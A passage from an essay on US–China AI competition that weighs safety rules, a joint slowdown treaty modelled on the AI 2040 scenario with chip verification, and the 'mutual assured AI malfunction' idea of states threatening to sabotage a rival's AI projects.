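The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported his proposal. Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times saw the plan as a way to hold China back. Each side is talking about a different part of the plan, since the slowdown would help China and the chip and distillation controls would hurt it.

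Ordinary safety rules would reduce the United States' lead far less than a pause would. A developer can test a model for a few weeks without losing half a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that audits and chip-location checks would reduce the lead very little.

### If the two governments make a deal

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, now recommends that the US and Chinese governments slow AI development together. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, illustrates this recommendation and is not a forecast. In it, the two governments agree on Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They regulate frontier AI jointly, ban runaway intelligence explosions and make research open.

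Inspectors would have to know where nearly all of the world's AI chips are. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo explains that the countries would declare about 99% of them. The scenario assumes that a secret Chinese project in 2029 would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the around 100 million used for declared AI research. The secret project could still use openly published algorithms, so the plan favours progress that comes from adding chips, which a secret project couldn't easily copy.

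Such an agreement would probably help a latecomer more than any state subsidy could, because China would learn the leader's methods openly and the leader would no longer pull away. Whether China caught up would depend on how the agreement divided the chips. A treaty that froze today's shares would preserve much of the American advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter halt led by the United States and China, and acknowledges that the halt would give up the American lead.

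One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China would gain from signing the agreement and cheating, even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still slow the United States. But the agreement would also slow China's declared research. China would have at least as much reason to fear cheating, because the United States would have the larger secret project if each country hid 1% of its chips.

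Verification is a more serious problem. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many of the necessary inspection tools don't exist yet. He argues that both governments would still have to trust the inspectors, the initial declarations and the rules for settling disputes. Even a good inspection system wouldn't give a government a reason to stay in an agreement once it thought it could win by leaving.

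A large American lead can make a deal with China more likely or less likely. Anthropic thinks talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. But a country that far ahead can slow down alone, so it has less need of a treaty. Trump, who thinks the lead is large, gave it as a reason not to share technology, while Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the same confidence makes Trump more willing to talk.

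So far the two governments have agreed only on much smaller steps. In September they decided to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. In November they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement limits research. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

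### If a rival threatens sabotage

A country that can't catch up or get a treaty might try to stop the leader by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue that rivals would sabotage the AI projects of any state that seemed about to gain control through superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying and then corrupt training runs through cyberattacks. If that failed, it could attack power supplies or data centres.

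China may already have ways to spy on or sabotage American data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese-made components in them could allow this, and that replacing the suppliers would take years. Threatening to use this access would give China bargaining power even if it never carried out an attack. Plan A, described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would deliberately give each country this kind of leverage over the other. Each would hold a kill switch for the other's systems, and both would put data centres where the other could destroy them.

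The threat of attack works only if the follower notices a dangerous project in time and can do lasting damage. A giant data centre takes months to build and is visible from space, but a software intelligence explosion inside existing data centres might give no such warning. The leader could move its work to other sites after an attack. The United States could also retaliate, and China, which has far fewer chips, would lose a larger share of its capacity from an attack of the same size.

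Sabotage also wouldn't improve the follower's own models. It would give China time to build chips and do research, if the conflict didn't destroy the means to do either. China would have to act early. In Sytsma's simulations, denying the leader chips worked against an intelligence explosion about twice as often when the follower didn't wait, though even then it usually failed.
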